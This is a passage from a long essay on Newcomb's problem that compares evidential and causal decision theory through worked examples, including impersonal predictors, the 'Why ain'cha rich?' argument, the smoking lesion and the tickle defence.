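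Otherwise, the figure varies. If *R* is 0.7 and two categories contain 60% and 40% of the population, members of the larger one should have a confidence of 0.727 and members of the smaller one 0.660. Private knowledge can matter more. Participants who know they have a trait that only 20% of people share, such as having got a headache while deliberating, might have a confidence of only 0.562 in a predictor who doesn't take the trait into account. Neal regards such knowledge as the biggest threat to a genuine case, though a predictor can reduce the threat by keeping the categories secret or making them narrow.

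A strong preference for the prize makes this threat less serious than it looks. In the most lopsided of Neal's two-category examples, people in the smaller category should be 76.9% confident that the prediction is right if they take one box and only 28.7% confident if they take both. The probability that the closed box is full is then 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, so *d* is 0.056. This is a poor Newcomb problem by Neal's conditions, but with a possible $1,000,000 in the closed box and $1,000 in the open one, EDT still favours one-boxing by $55,000. The more the agent cares about the closed box, the more exactly the agent's private knowledge would have to screen off the act for the two theories to agree.

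Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers in earlier games. One box held 20 points and the other might hold 250. They said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the points there, against 17% of those who took both, but the program didn't exist. Of the participants, 65% took only the second box and the rest took both. The experimenters later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have been right about 70% of the time for each group. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. Only about a dollar was at stake, so some participants may have cared more about other things than about the points.

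### One prediction for everybody

Neal has argued that such cases are possible, but he still has to show that two-boxing is right in them. He begins with the smoking case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that a person in this case should smoke, but they may agree only because the smoker's craving could reveal the lesion before the choice is made. So Neal changes the example so that everybody wants to smoke and has the same beliefs, and the lesion makes people more likely to reason in a way that leads them to smoke. Ahmed dismisses this kind of case as absurd, but Neal sees nothing impossible in it and thinks one should still smoke.

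Neal next introduces his *impersonal Newcomb problem*, in which the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population. It fills everybody's closed box if most people would take one box and leaves everybody's empty if most would take two. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it would make. Neal suggests keeping them ignorant of this by recruiting a group that nobody has views about, such as Canadians who have bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

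If a participant initially thinks the two majorities are equally likely, and regards themselves as typical, their own choice is evidence about everyone else's. The probability that the box is full given that they take one box is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. By the same reasoning, it is 0.2 if they take both. These are the same probabilities as with a personal predictor who is right 80% of the time, so EDT recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff $599,000 higher than two-boxing.

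| | Most take one box | Most take both boxes | Average over both populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers receive | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Two-boxers receive | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

The last column assumes two populations of equal size. One-boxers do much better overall because most of them live in the population where the box is full. But within each population, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead, and nobody can move to the other population by changing their choice. Neal answers the one-boxers' taunt, "Why ain'cha rich?", by pointing out that no one-boxer here is richer than a two-boxer who faced the same prediction.

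Elections can have the same structure, and in Neal's example EDT's recommendation is especially odd. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people are conservatives. She thinks her decision about whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home, because her voting would be evidence that the conservatives are turning out. The more she cares about the result, the stronger this reason becomes. Under CDT, caring more gives her a slightly stronger reason to vote, because her vote has a tiny chance of deciding the election.

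From here, Neal returns to the ordinary problem with a predictor who uses categories. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in their religion, their reading, their diet and perhaps their skill at bowling. A participant has no idea which differences explain the predictor's success. But if they did know the full causal story, Neal argues, it would be clear that they should take both boxes, and since this is true of every possible story, they should also take both when they don't know which is correct. (He limits this conclusion to predictors of this kind, and allows one-boxing if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts.)

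This last step applies Preference Reflection again, this time to a question about causes instead of the box, which is why Ahmed rejects it. He was answering John Pollock, who imagined that the predictor relies on a gene the participant can be tested for. Pollock said everyone agrees that one should take both boxes whatever the result, so one should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. The act is a symptom of what is in the box only until the test is taken, so an agent can rationally choose differently before and after it.

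Neal thinks EDT would also lead people to pay a small sum to learn whether they have the lesion, and then to smoke regardless of the result, which seems irrational to him. Whether EDT would do so depends on how likely people who pay are to get cancer. In the earlier smoking example, smoking scored −7 under EDT and abstaining −2. If half of the people who pay for the test go on to get cancer, paying and then smoking scores −4 minus the fee, so EDT would recommend abstaining without the test. It would recommend paying only if willingness to pay were itself evidence of a low risk of cancer.

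Neal's examples make it harder to blame the disagreement on a magical predictor, but they are less likely to persuade someone who would take one box in the impersonal problem. Neal attributes that choice to what Shafir and Tversky call quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something they are uncertain about. But a convinced evidentialist counts what an act indicates about other Canadians as part of its value, without thinking that one-boxing affects them.

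### When the agent must also bet

Two-boxers often object that one-boxers could have done better and knew it when they chose. Ahmed tries to show that two-boxers aren't entitled to this objection. It relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates the sequential version.

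His example is the Newcomb insurance problem, in which the agent chooses boxes and then has to bet on whether the prediction was right before seeing what the closed box holds. In Ahmed's version, the open box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Betting that the prediction was wrong wins $75 or loses $25, as before, and betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. The table gives the totals, with EDT's values for a predictor who is right 80% of the time.

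| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | EDT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $85 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | $15 |

An agent who uses CDT and thinks ahead knows that when the time comes to bet, it will be 80% confident in the prediction, so betting "right" will be worth $5 and betting "wrong" −$5. Since it will bet "right", it wants its choice of boxes to match the prediction. It will take one box if it thinks the predictor expected that, and both if not. Either way, its plan does worse than another plan in every state. One box with a "right" bet always pays $50 less than both boxes with a "wrong" bet, and both boxes with a "right" bet always pays $50 less than one box with a "wrong" bet.

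So the agent knew it could have done better. Ahmed acknowledges that the same is true of an agent who follows EDT, who also takes one box and bets "right". He claims only that two-boxers can't use the complaint against one-boxers if their own theory is open to it, not that the example favours EDT.

Neal replies that the problem could not arise with any ordinary predictor. An agent who uses CDT to choose among the four plans is like his button-presser, wavering between the two plans that include a "wrong" bet until the timer runs out. But if the final choice is random and unconnected to the prediction, a predictor who is equally likely to have predicted either act will be right only half the time. The example needs a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, because only then is "right" the better bet. This is a good objection to supposing that such an agent is predictable, but it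 has less force against the agent just described, who treats the bet as a later decision and so can settle on one box or two without wavering.

Schwarz's reply in another post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, does apply to that agent. He argues that the original principle is plausible because an agent should make the most of the decision it faces. At the first stage, the agent controls only which boxes it takes, and it has to treat its later bet much as it would treat someone else's action. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may both know that they would do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Similarly, the agent at the first stage can't bring about the plan of taking both boxes and betting "wrong", because it knows that it will bet "right".

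Schwarz admits it is still puzzling that CDT gives different advice depending on whether the agent makes the choices together or one after the other, even though the agent learns nothing between the two stages and wants the same things throughout. He accepts this mismatch between planning and carrying out a plan, and says it is not obviously a flaw. This seems a fair defence of the two-boxer's complaint in the original problem, where there is only one choice and the agent controls all of it.

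Schwarz's preferred version of CDT does make the choice depend on *M*, though, which matters for an agent with a strong preference. In the insurance problem with a very reliable predictor, the agent can settle on one box and expect $125, or on both and expect $25, and neither decision gives it a reason to switch. Schwarz recommends the better of these stable decisions, which is to take one box. It is better by the $100 in the closed box. If that prize were a million dollars, one-boxing would be better by a million, and if there were no prize, the two decisions would be equally good. The prize makes this difference even though the agent has no influence over whether it is there. *M* has no such effect in the original problem, where two-boxing is the only stable decision. Nor does it have this effect in the insurance problem if the agent simply acts on its initial beliefs, as Ahmed supposes.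 One-boxing is then better by $100 if the predictor expected it and worse by $100 if not. That $100 is the gap between winning and losing the later bet, and the size of the prize cancels out.

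## Why take one box when the prize matters most?

Nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, and nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. One-boxers think this record matters more than any argument about what is already in the box. They find it even stranger that someone who desperately needs the prize would choose to join the poorer group.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Ahmed and Huw Price turned the record into an argument against CDT in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

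1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers.
2. Everybody can see this.
3. So one-boxing is foreseeably the better option.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to an option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. A causalist can accept the first two steps of their argument and still deny that two-boxing is a bad choice, so the argument needs some connection between doing well on average and choosing well.

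That connection can't just be that the rational act is the one with the highest average return. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an act's average return is its value under EDT, so this would assume what the one-boxer is trying to prove. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: people who follow EDT end up richer, and the best explanation is that EDT's advice is good.

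Lewis gave a different explanation in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He said that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because by the time they chose, it wasn't there for them to take. The predictor had left it only for people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis called these people "pre-rewarded" to make clear that their irrational act had not earned them the money.

Lewis hoped one-boxers would at least agree that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, but he found that they could consistently deny it. Suppose the predictor instead promises the million to anyone who makes whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, the promise makes one-boxing strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, neither is irrational, so the closed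 box is always empty and two-boxing is better by $1,000, which contradicts the tie. The predictor therefore cannot keep its promise. As a result, someone who follows EDT never has to explain knowingly passing up an act that came with a fortune, while someone who follows CDT does. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

The satirical dialogue *Newcomb University* has a harsher version of the taunt. It describes certain electrical outlets that are harmless to children, animals and first-year students, but shock experts in shock avoidance, who stick their fingers in. The experts could say that they are unlucky in their outlets, but it is hard to feel much sympathy when their own advice singles them out for shocks.

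### Blue eyes and equal opportunities

Wells defends Lewis's explanation with a case he calls *Bluecomb*. The boxes are the same, but instead of a predictor there is an observer, who looked at the agent yesterday and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the closed box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer only because of the observer's policy, and he would get another $1,000 each month if he took both boxes.

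Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property, *E*, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that *E* explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes explain Blue's. The two groups had unequal opportunities, so we can't judge who chose well by comparing their winnings.

A one-boxer can answer that Green knows the colour of her own eyes. If she took one box next month, she would almost certainly get nothing, and she could see this from the records of other green-eyed people. Wells accepts that EDT recommends both boxes in Bluecomb because an agent's knowledge of its eye colour screens off its choice. But an agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether it has *E*. Among the people who are like this agent as far as it can tell, those who take one box do far better.

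Causalists will say that the agent's ignorance makes no difference, because taking both boxes is better with or without *E*. So the dispute is over which people to compare. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares people who face the same box contents, and among them the two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, and among them the one-boxers are ahead. Schwarz notes that everyone who flies first class is rich, but that this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. He admits that he can't justify his comparison without assuming something evidentialists reject, and he thinks Ahmed can't justify his either.

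Ahmed has also tried to show that the two-boxers did have the opportunity. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. Black, a neurosurgeon, has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a pattern that always comes before a decision to vote for McCain, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never interfered.

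In Ahmed's version, Jones chooses between two buttons, and one of them pays him $1,000. If the chip detects the pattern that precedes pressing the other button, Black sets the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones then presses. Jones takes the $1,000. Ahmed reasons as follows:

- Jones could have pressed the other button, because nobody would have stopped him.
- He could not have pressed it without getting the million, because Black had arranged things to prevent that, just as he had arranged to prevent a vote for McCain.
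- So Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

A causalist can reply that an opportunity depends on what would have happened with the past held fixed. The chip had detected nothing, so Jones would not have got the million if he had pressed the other button. Ahmed grants this, but points out that in the same sense Jones could have voted for McCain, since the chip had detected nothing in that case either. The causalist must then give up a popular verdict about Frankfurt's examples, which is not a large concession for someone who already thinks that choices should depend on what would happen with the past held fixed.

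### Games in which EDT's followers are poorer

If being richer on average were a sign of choosing well, then cases where EDT's followers are poorer on average should count against EDT. Schwarz gives an example from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

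EDT recommends the Red Sox whether you hear that you will win or that you will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So people who follow EDT always back the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents a game, while people who follow CDT back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed answers that "foreseeably" should mean foreseeable on the agent's evidence at the time of the bet. Someone who knows that their bet will win can foresee doing better by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz replies that this amounts to judging decisions by their expected value given the act, which is what EDT does. The argument from riches was supposed to rely only on the fact that one group has more money.

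Wells offers a game in which, he argues, everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin has decided whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is obviously foolish. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
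- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, paying for the box is evidence that the predictor predicted the payment, which is only possible if the box holds the cheque. Under EDT, paying is then worth $3,000 and taking the box for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is still better, at −$3,667 compared with −$4,000 for taking the box for free. An agent that follows EDT knows that if it looked, it would pay for the box either way, which would cost it $2,000 on average. It therefore pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a round. An agent that follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free,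 and gains $1,000 a round.

It might help an agent using EDT to bind itself in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that agents using CDT can't bind themselves in this game either, and they still do better. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that the example could describe any of four decision problems, and that agents using EDT do at least as well in all of them. According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents start with different evidence, because each knows which theory it will use later. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where one agent expects a full box and the other an empty one. If this difference makes the comparison unfair, one-boxers can't use their own wealth as an argument.

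Weatherson also has an example that avoids this complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees the result. The agent says "Up" or "Down", and a demon, who has already predicted the agent's strategy with near-perfect accuracy, guesses how the coin landed. These are the agent's payoffs:

| Coin | Agent says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
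| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible agent says "Up" on heads. On tails, EDT recommends "Down", which is worth 44 because the demon will have predicted it and will guess correctly. Saying "Up" on tails is worth only 34 if the demon predicted it, because the demon then learns nothing and guesses at random. But an agent that follows EDT always reveals the coin, so it gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" both times, so the demon has to guess at random. This is worth 127 on average, mainly because the agent sometimes gets 400.

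If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, EDT's followers become the richer group. But this change doesn't affect what either theory recommends, and the theories disagree only about what to do on tails, where that payoff isn't available. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use the argument from riches. His example shows only that one-boxers need a better reason than getting richer, not that one-boxing is wrong.

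### An agent that has to win

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) bases the argument from riches on a different claim, that rational agents should win, meaning that they should get what they care about, including other people's happiness. He concludes that we should look at which agents get the most and revise our idea of what is reasonable to fit. An agent should keep its preferences and give up any method of reasoning that makes it lose. He says it would be absurd to start preferring $1,000 to $1,000,000 just so that a favourite method no longer looks bad.

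Yudkowsky rejects Lewis's claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it, and anybody can choose to take one box. The winners would deserve no credit if the predictor instead rewarded people for having a certain gene, or for using the rule of picking whichever option came last in the alphabet.

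Yudkowsky also discusses an exchange from James Joyce's book on CDT. Irene left the $1,000 and got the million, while Rachel took the $1,000. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses the money, but says she is wishing for the options Irene had and would still take the $1,000 whatever type she was. Yudkowsky thinks this is a mistake, because only a choice separates Rachel from Irene's million, and people should never envy someone else's choice when they could simply make it themselves.

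The weak point is the word "simply". If Rachel copied Irene now, with her own box already empty, she would get nothing. She envies Irene because the predictor expected Irene to take one box, and Rachel can't now change what it predicted about her. Yudkowsky is right that even causalists would commit themselves to one box if they could do so before the prediction, but that commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. His argument also needs the claim that an agent should choose now as it would have wanted to commit itself to choosing then. He acknowledged that the post was not a decisive objection to CDT and that he had not published the theory behind it. His *Timeless Decision Theory* later described a theory that takes one box and treats the agent as a computation that may be correlated with others. Functional decision theory develops a similar idea.

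### The daughter and the two serums

Yudkowsky suspects that people find it easy to recommend two boxes when the money isn't really in front of them. He asks you to suppose instead that your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The open box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the closed box might contain one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would then be tempted to make an "unreasonable" choice.

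He gives no calculation, but if the serums act independently, the chance that neither works is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, so taking both gives a 96% chance of a cure.

| Closed box | Chance of a cure with one box | Chance of a cure with both |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the better serum | 95% | 96% |
| Empty | 0% | 20% |

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.95*R*, and two-boxing is worth 0.96(1 − *R*) + 0.2*R*. One-boxing is better if *R* exceeds 0.96/1.71, or about 0.56. With a 90% predictor, the chance of a cure is 85.5% given one-boxing and 27.6% given two-boxing. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by between 1 and 20 percentage points, depending on how likely the closed box is to be full. (If an uncured patient has a 10% chance of surviving anyway, all the differences shrink by a tenth and the threshold stays the same. It is also about 0.56 if she can take only one serum.)

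Loving your daughter more doesn't change either theory's advice, because both boxes serve the same end and caring more about her only scales up every utility. EDT's case for one-boxing is weaker here than in the money version, because the sure gain is about a fifth of the prize instead of a thousandth. With the money, a predictor only had to be right 50.05% of the time for EDT to favor one box.

The same is true of Yudkowsky's other example, an asteroid heading for Earth. The open box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the closed box might hold one that always works. EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.53. The stakes are extremely high, but again they are the same for both choices. If the perfect deflector is there, the other one adds nothing, so two-boxing is better only if the closed box is empty.

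Still, the serum case has some force. A parent would not be consoled by having lost reasonably, so anyone who recommends taking both boxes has to believe that this is really the best way to save the child. That makes the case a good test of whether people believe their own theory, but a causalist can pass it. If the closed box is empty, a parent who leaves the other serum behind gives up the only treatment available, which would be just as distressing to watch as a two-boxer failing to get the better serum. The example therefore makes the choice more painful without favouring either side.

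Ahmed discusses an example from William MacAskill in which the closed box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the open box holds a stick of gum. *M* is enormous compared with *k*, so EDT recommends taking only the closed box if the predictor is even slightly better than chance. Ahmed is inclined to agree with MacAskill that one should leave the gum. He thinks we could reasonably blame a two-boxer for betting other people's lives on outwitting the predictor, even if the two-boxer protested that the children were beyond saving by the time of the choice.

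It is hard not to share this reaction, but the gum is worth so little that many things could explain the reaction. Even under CDT, someone who gave even a one-in-a-billion chance to their choice affecting the box should leave the gum. The serum is a cleaner test because, under CDT, it would take a much larger doubt of this kind to justify leaving the weaker serum behind. A parent who thinks the closed box is probably empty would need a credence of nearly 20% that their choice determines its contents.

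### A copy in another room

A better reason for one-boxing would explain how an agent's choice could matter to something it can't cause. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that we can in some sense "control" events we have no causal contact with, including past ones. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect copies of a deterministic computer program. Each copy wants money only for itself, and must either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. The copies are far apart and receive exactly the same inputs, so they do the same things.

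| | The copy sends | The copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the same four sums as in Newcomb's problem, and keeping the money dominates. CDT therefore recommends keeping it, and both copies end up with $1,000. But the copies can't act differently, so the top-right and bottom-left outcomes, where one sends and the other keeps, cannot occur. If you send, so will your copy, and you will get a million dollars. Carlsmith thinks you can therefore write on a whiteboard light-years away by writing on yours, since your copy will write whatever you write.

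If that is right, the distance between you and your copy shouldn't matter, and it is hard to see why a difference in time should. If a predictor ran an exact copy of you yesterday and filled the box based on its choice, that copy would be in the same position as the one in the other room. One-boxing would then make sense as a way of settling what you and the copy both do, and an agent that cared more about the prize would have more reason to do it.

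Carlsmith calls it "wild and disorienting" that we should have such control, and he is unsure how much follows from it. The intuition behind two-boxing remains, since no signal passes between the rooms and yesterday's events are over. But people who assume the argument must be wrong somewhere, because they find it obvious that nobody can control the past, still have to say whether they would keep the $1,000 when playing against their own exact copy. I suspect few would do so with a clear conscience.

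The example supports one-boxing only against some predictors. Neal's statistician sorts people by height and education and doesn't run anything like a copy of them. Two people in the same category can easily choose differently, so all four outcomes remain possible. According to EDT, a statistician who is right 77% of the time and an exact copy differ only in degree. Someone who finds Carlsmith's case convincing needn't agree, because the case is convincing on the grounds that the two choices must match.

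### Might the agent be the simulation?

Many versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor who is never wrong. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the Predictor has played hundreds of times without a mistake. Neal believes that a predictor this good would have to simulate the chooser's thinking in detail. The simulated chooser would have the same thoughts and see the same boxes, so a chooser couldn't be sure of being the real one.

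This matters under CDT because the simulation's choice causes the box to be full or empty. Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. Assume that the simulation cares about what the real person receives and that the $1,000 it sees is worthless.

- If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing gains *M* for the real person.
- If the agent is the real person, one-boxing loses *k*.

CDT then recommends one-boxing if *sM* exceeds (1 − *s*)*k*. At the usual stakes, a credence of about one in a thousand is enough. If the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500. A stronger preference for the prize makes one-boxing more attractive, as it does under EDT, but under CDT this is only because the agent may be able to bring the prize about.

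The obvious objection is that this changes the problem. An agent that thinks it might be the simulation also thinks its choice might determine whether the box is filled, which Nozick's version rules out. A causalist can therefore take one box here without conceding anything about the original case. The argument also fails if the simulation cares only about itself and expects to vanish when the prediction is finished, because it has nothing to gain from a full box.

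It's also doubtful that accurate prediction always requires a simulation. Ahmed describes a 2008 brain-imaging experiment in which people chose freely between two buttons, and activity in the frontopolar cortex carried information about their choice some seven seconds before they pressed. He asks us to imagine a predictor that uses a very reliable signal of this kind. It would only have to read the signal, without reproducing the thoughts behind the choice, so a person who knew this would have no reason to suspect that they were simulated. Under CDT, they should again take both boxes, whatever the closed one might hold.

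## Can the strong preference itself reveal what is in the box?

The predictor with the brain scanner relies on something inside the agent that comes before the choice. If the agent could notice the same thing, it would be in the position of the philosophy student on the game show, who learned nothing new from her choice, and EDT would recommend both boxes. An agent can notice its own desires more easily than anything else about itself, so some defenders of EDT have argued that an agent that clearly knows its desires never faces a conflict between the two theories. The argument works only if the desire accounts for almost all of the link between the act and the state, and when the agent strongly prefers the prize, the part left unexplained must be very small.

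### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually test this argument on the smoking case, in which smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and a strong desire to smoke. *Smoking lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, criticizes the story as needlessly confusing because it reverses the facts about tobacco.

As in the earlier versions, CDT recommends smoking and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an EDT agent called Eve refrains from smoking for the same reason she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The models of her beliefs in the two problems differ only in the names of the variables.

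In an invented population of 2,000, half the people have the lesion. The desire to smoke is present in 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else. The probability of smoking is 0.8 for people with the desire and 0.2 for people without it, whether or not they have the lesion.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire, smoke | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Desire, abstain | 180 | 20 | 90% |
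| No desire, smoke | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| No desire, abstain | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Of the 1,000 smokers, 740 have the lesion, compared with 260 of the 1,000 abstainers. For somebody who knows nothing about their own desires, the probability of having the lesion is 0.74 if they smoke and 0.26 if they abstain, so *d* is 0.48. If being free of the lesion is worth 1,000 to them and smoking is worth 1, EDT favours abstaining by 479.

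Somebody who notices a strong desire to smoke is in the top two rows. They should be 90% confident that they have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. The desire screens off the act from the lesion, so EDT now favours smoking by 1.

### Eells and Jeffrey

The name "tickle defence" comes from a thought experiment. Huttegger asks us to imagine feeling a tickle in the left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box, and at no other time. Someone who attends to the tickle learns nothing further from their choice. Real predictors do not supply tickles, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing its own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in steps like these:

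1. A common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
2. Given those beliefs and desires, the act is therefore equally probable with or without the common cause.
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so the common cause is also equally probable whichever act the agent performs.
4. The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about the common cause. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore gets no evidence about the state from its act.

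The argument depends mostly on step 1. A lesion might also affect how people reason about what to do, or how often they act against their own judgement. Eells replied that a rational agent would expect its training and genetic make-up to outweigh any influence the lesion had on which act it judged correct. This reply is plausible for a lesion that produces a craving, but much less so for a predictor who has studied how the agent reasons.

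Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He thought an agent should evaluate its options using the probabilities it expects to have at the end of deliberation, when it knows what it has decided. By then, acting on the decision should reveal very little. In a passage about the prisoner's dilemma that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey says someone who knows their own decision knows "nearly as much" about the other prisoner's choice as they will after acting.

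For a small prize, knowing nearly as much is good enough. For a large one, we have to ask how near.

### How much evidence can be left over?

EDT agrees with CDT only if the difference the act still makes to the probability of the good state is less than *k*/*M*, the threshold derived earlier. When the prize is worth 1,000 times the sure gain, the threshold is 0.001. A remaining difference of 0.002 would then make EDT recommend abstaining, since 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, which exceeds the pleasure of smoking, worth 1.

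A small gap in smoking rates is enough to produce such a difference. Suppose 80% of carriers who feel the desire smoke, but 79.6% of non-carriers who feel it do. Among people with the desire, the probability of the lesion is then about 0.900 for those who smoke and 0.898 for those who abstain. A study would need about 150,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gap in smoking rates this small, so it would be hard to rule one out.

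An agent that can't rule out a gap also needs some idea of the gap's direction. If it thinks carriers with the desire are as likely to smoke slightly less than others as slightly more, the two possibilities roughly cancel, and EDT allows it to smoke. But the lesion is already known to promote smoking by one route, which is some reason to suspect that any other route would promote it too.

Uncertainty about the desire has a similar effect. Suppose the agent in the original example is nearly sure that it has the desire. Abstaining would then be slight evidence that it lacks the desire, and so slight evidence that it doesn't have the lesion.

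| Agent's credence that it has the desire | Difference the act still makes | EDT abstains if *M* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 | 2.1 × *k* |
| 90% | 0.22 | 4.5 × *k* |
| 99% | 0.029 | 34 × *k* |
| 99.9% | 0.0030 | 334 × *k* |
| 100% | 0 | No value is large enough |

Someone who values being free of cancer at 20 times the pleasure of smoking can smoke if they are 99% sure of their desire. If they value it at a thousand times the pleasure, even being 99.9% sure is not enough.

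A contributor to the online discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* asks whether people can't simply check whether they enjoy smoking. The reply is that some versions of the problem allow this and others don't, and that there is no agreed version. Even if people can easily detect the desire, they may not easily detect its strength, which could be what distinguishes carriers.

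Lewis raised this difficulty in 1981. He conceded that the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But a partly rational agent might not know exactly how strong its desires are until it acts, and we can still ask what such an agent should do. Huttegger answers that agents with limited insight will find any decision theory hard to apply. CDT, for instance, requires them to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. In his view, we should compare the best version of EDT with the best version of CDT, which means giving both agents the self-knowledge they need. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that an agent can know its beliefs without being able to put them into words.

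This is a fair reply if the question is which theory is better in principle. It is less helpful to an actual person with a strong preference, because the table shows that they need far more self-knowledge than "knowing what you want" ordinarily means. They don't need it to follow CDT, because they can know that smoking does no harm however confused they are about their own desires.

### When wanting the million is the clue

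In Newcomb's problem, a strong preference for the prize could itself be evidence about what is in the box, whereas in the lesion case the evidence is a desire for the small gain. Suppose a predictor has found that 80% of people who badly want the million take one box, but only 20% of people who could do without it do so. It therefore fills the closed box for everyone who badly wants the million and leaves it empty for everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, the predictor is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

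An agent that did not know how much it wanted the million would take one box under EDT. But an agent that knows it wants the million badly, and knows the predictor's method, can infer from its preference that the box is full. It then has no evidential reason to leave the thousand, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, for a total of $1,001,000. An agent that could do without the million can infer that the box is empty, and should also take both.

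A predictor that used this method could not stay reliable for long among people who understood it. They would all take both boxes, and it would be wrong about every one of them who badly wanted the million. To stay reliable, it must rely on something beyond what participants know about their own preferences. This is the leftover evidence, and it matters most to people with a strong preference because their *k*/*M* is lowest.

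### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey described what an agent should know at the end of deliberation, but said less about how it reaches that point. Brian Skyrms developed a model of this process, which Huttegger explains. At each moment, the agent has some credence, *x*, that it will end up taking both boxes. Under Skyrms's *law of motion*, *x* rises while EDT assigns two-boxing the higher value, falls while it assigns one-boxing the higher value, and stays the same when the values are equal.

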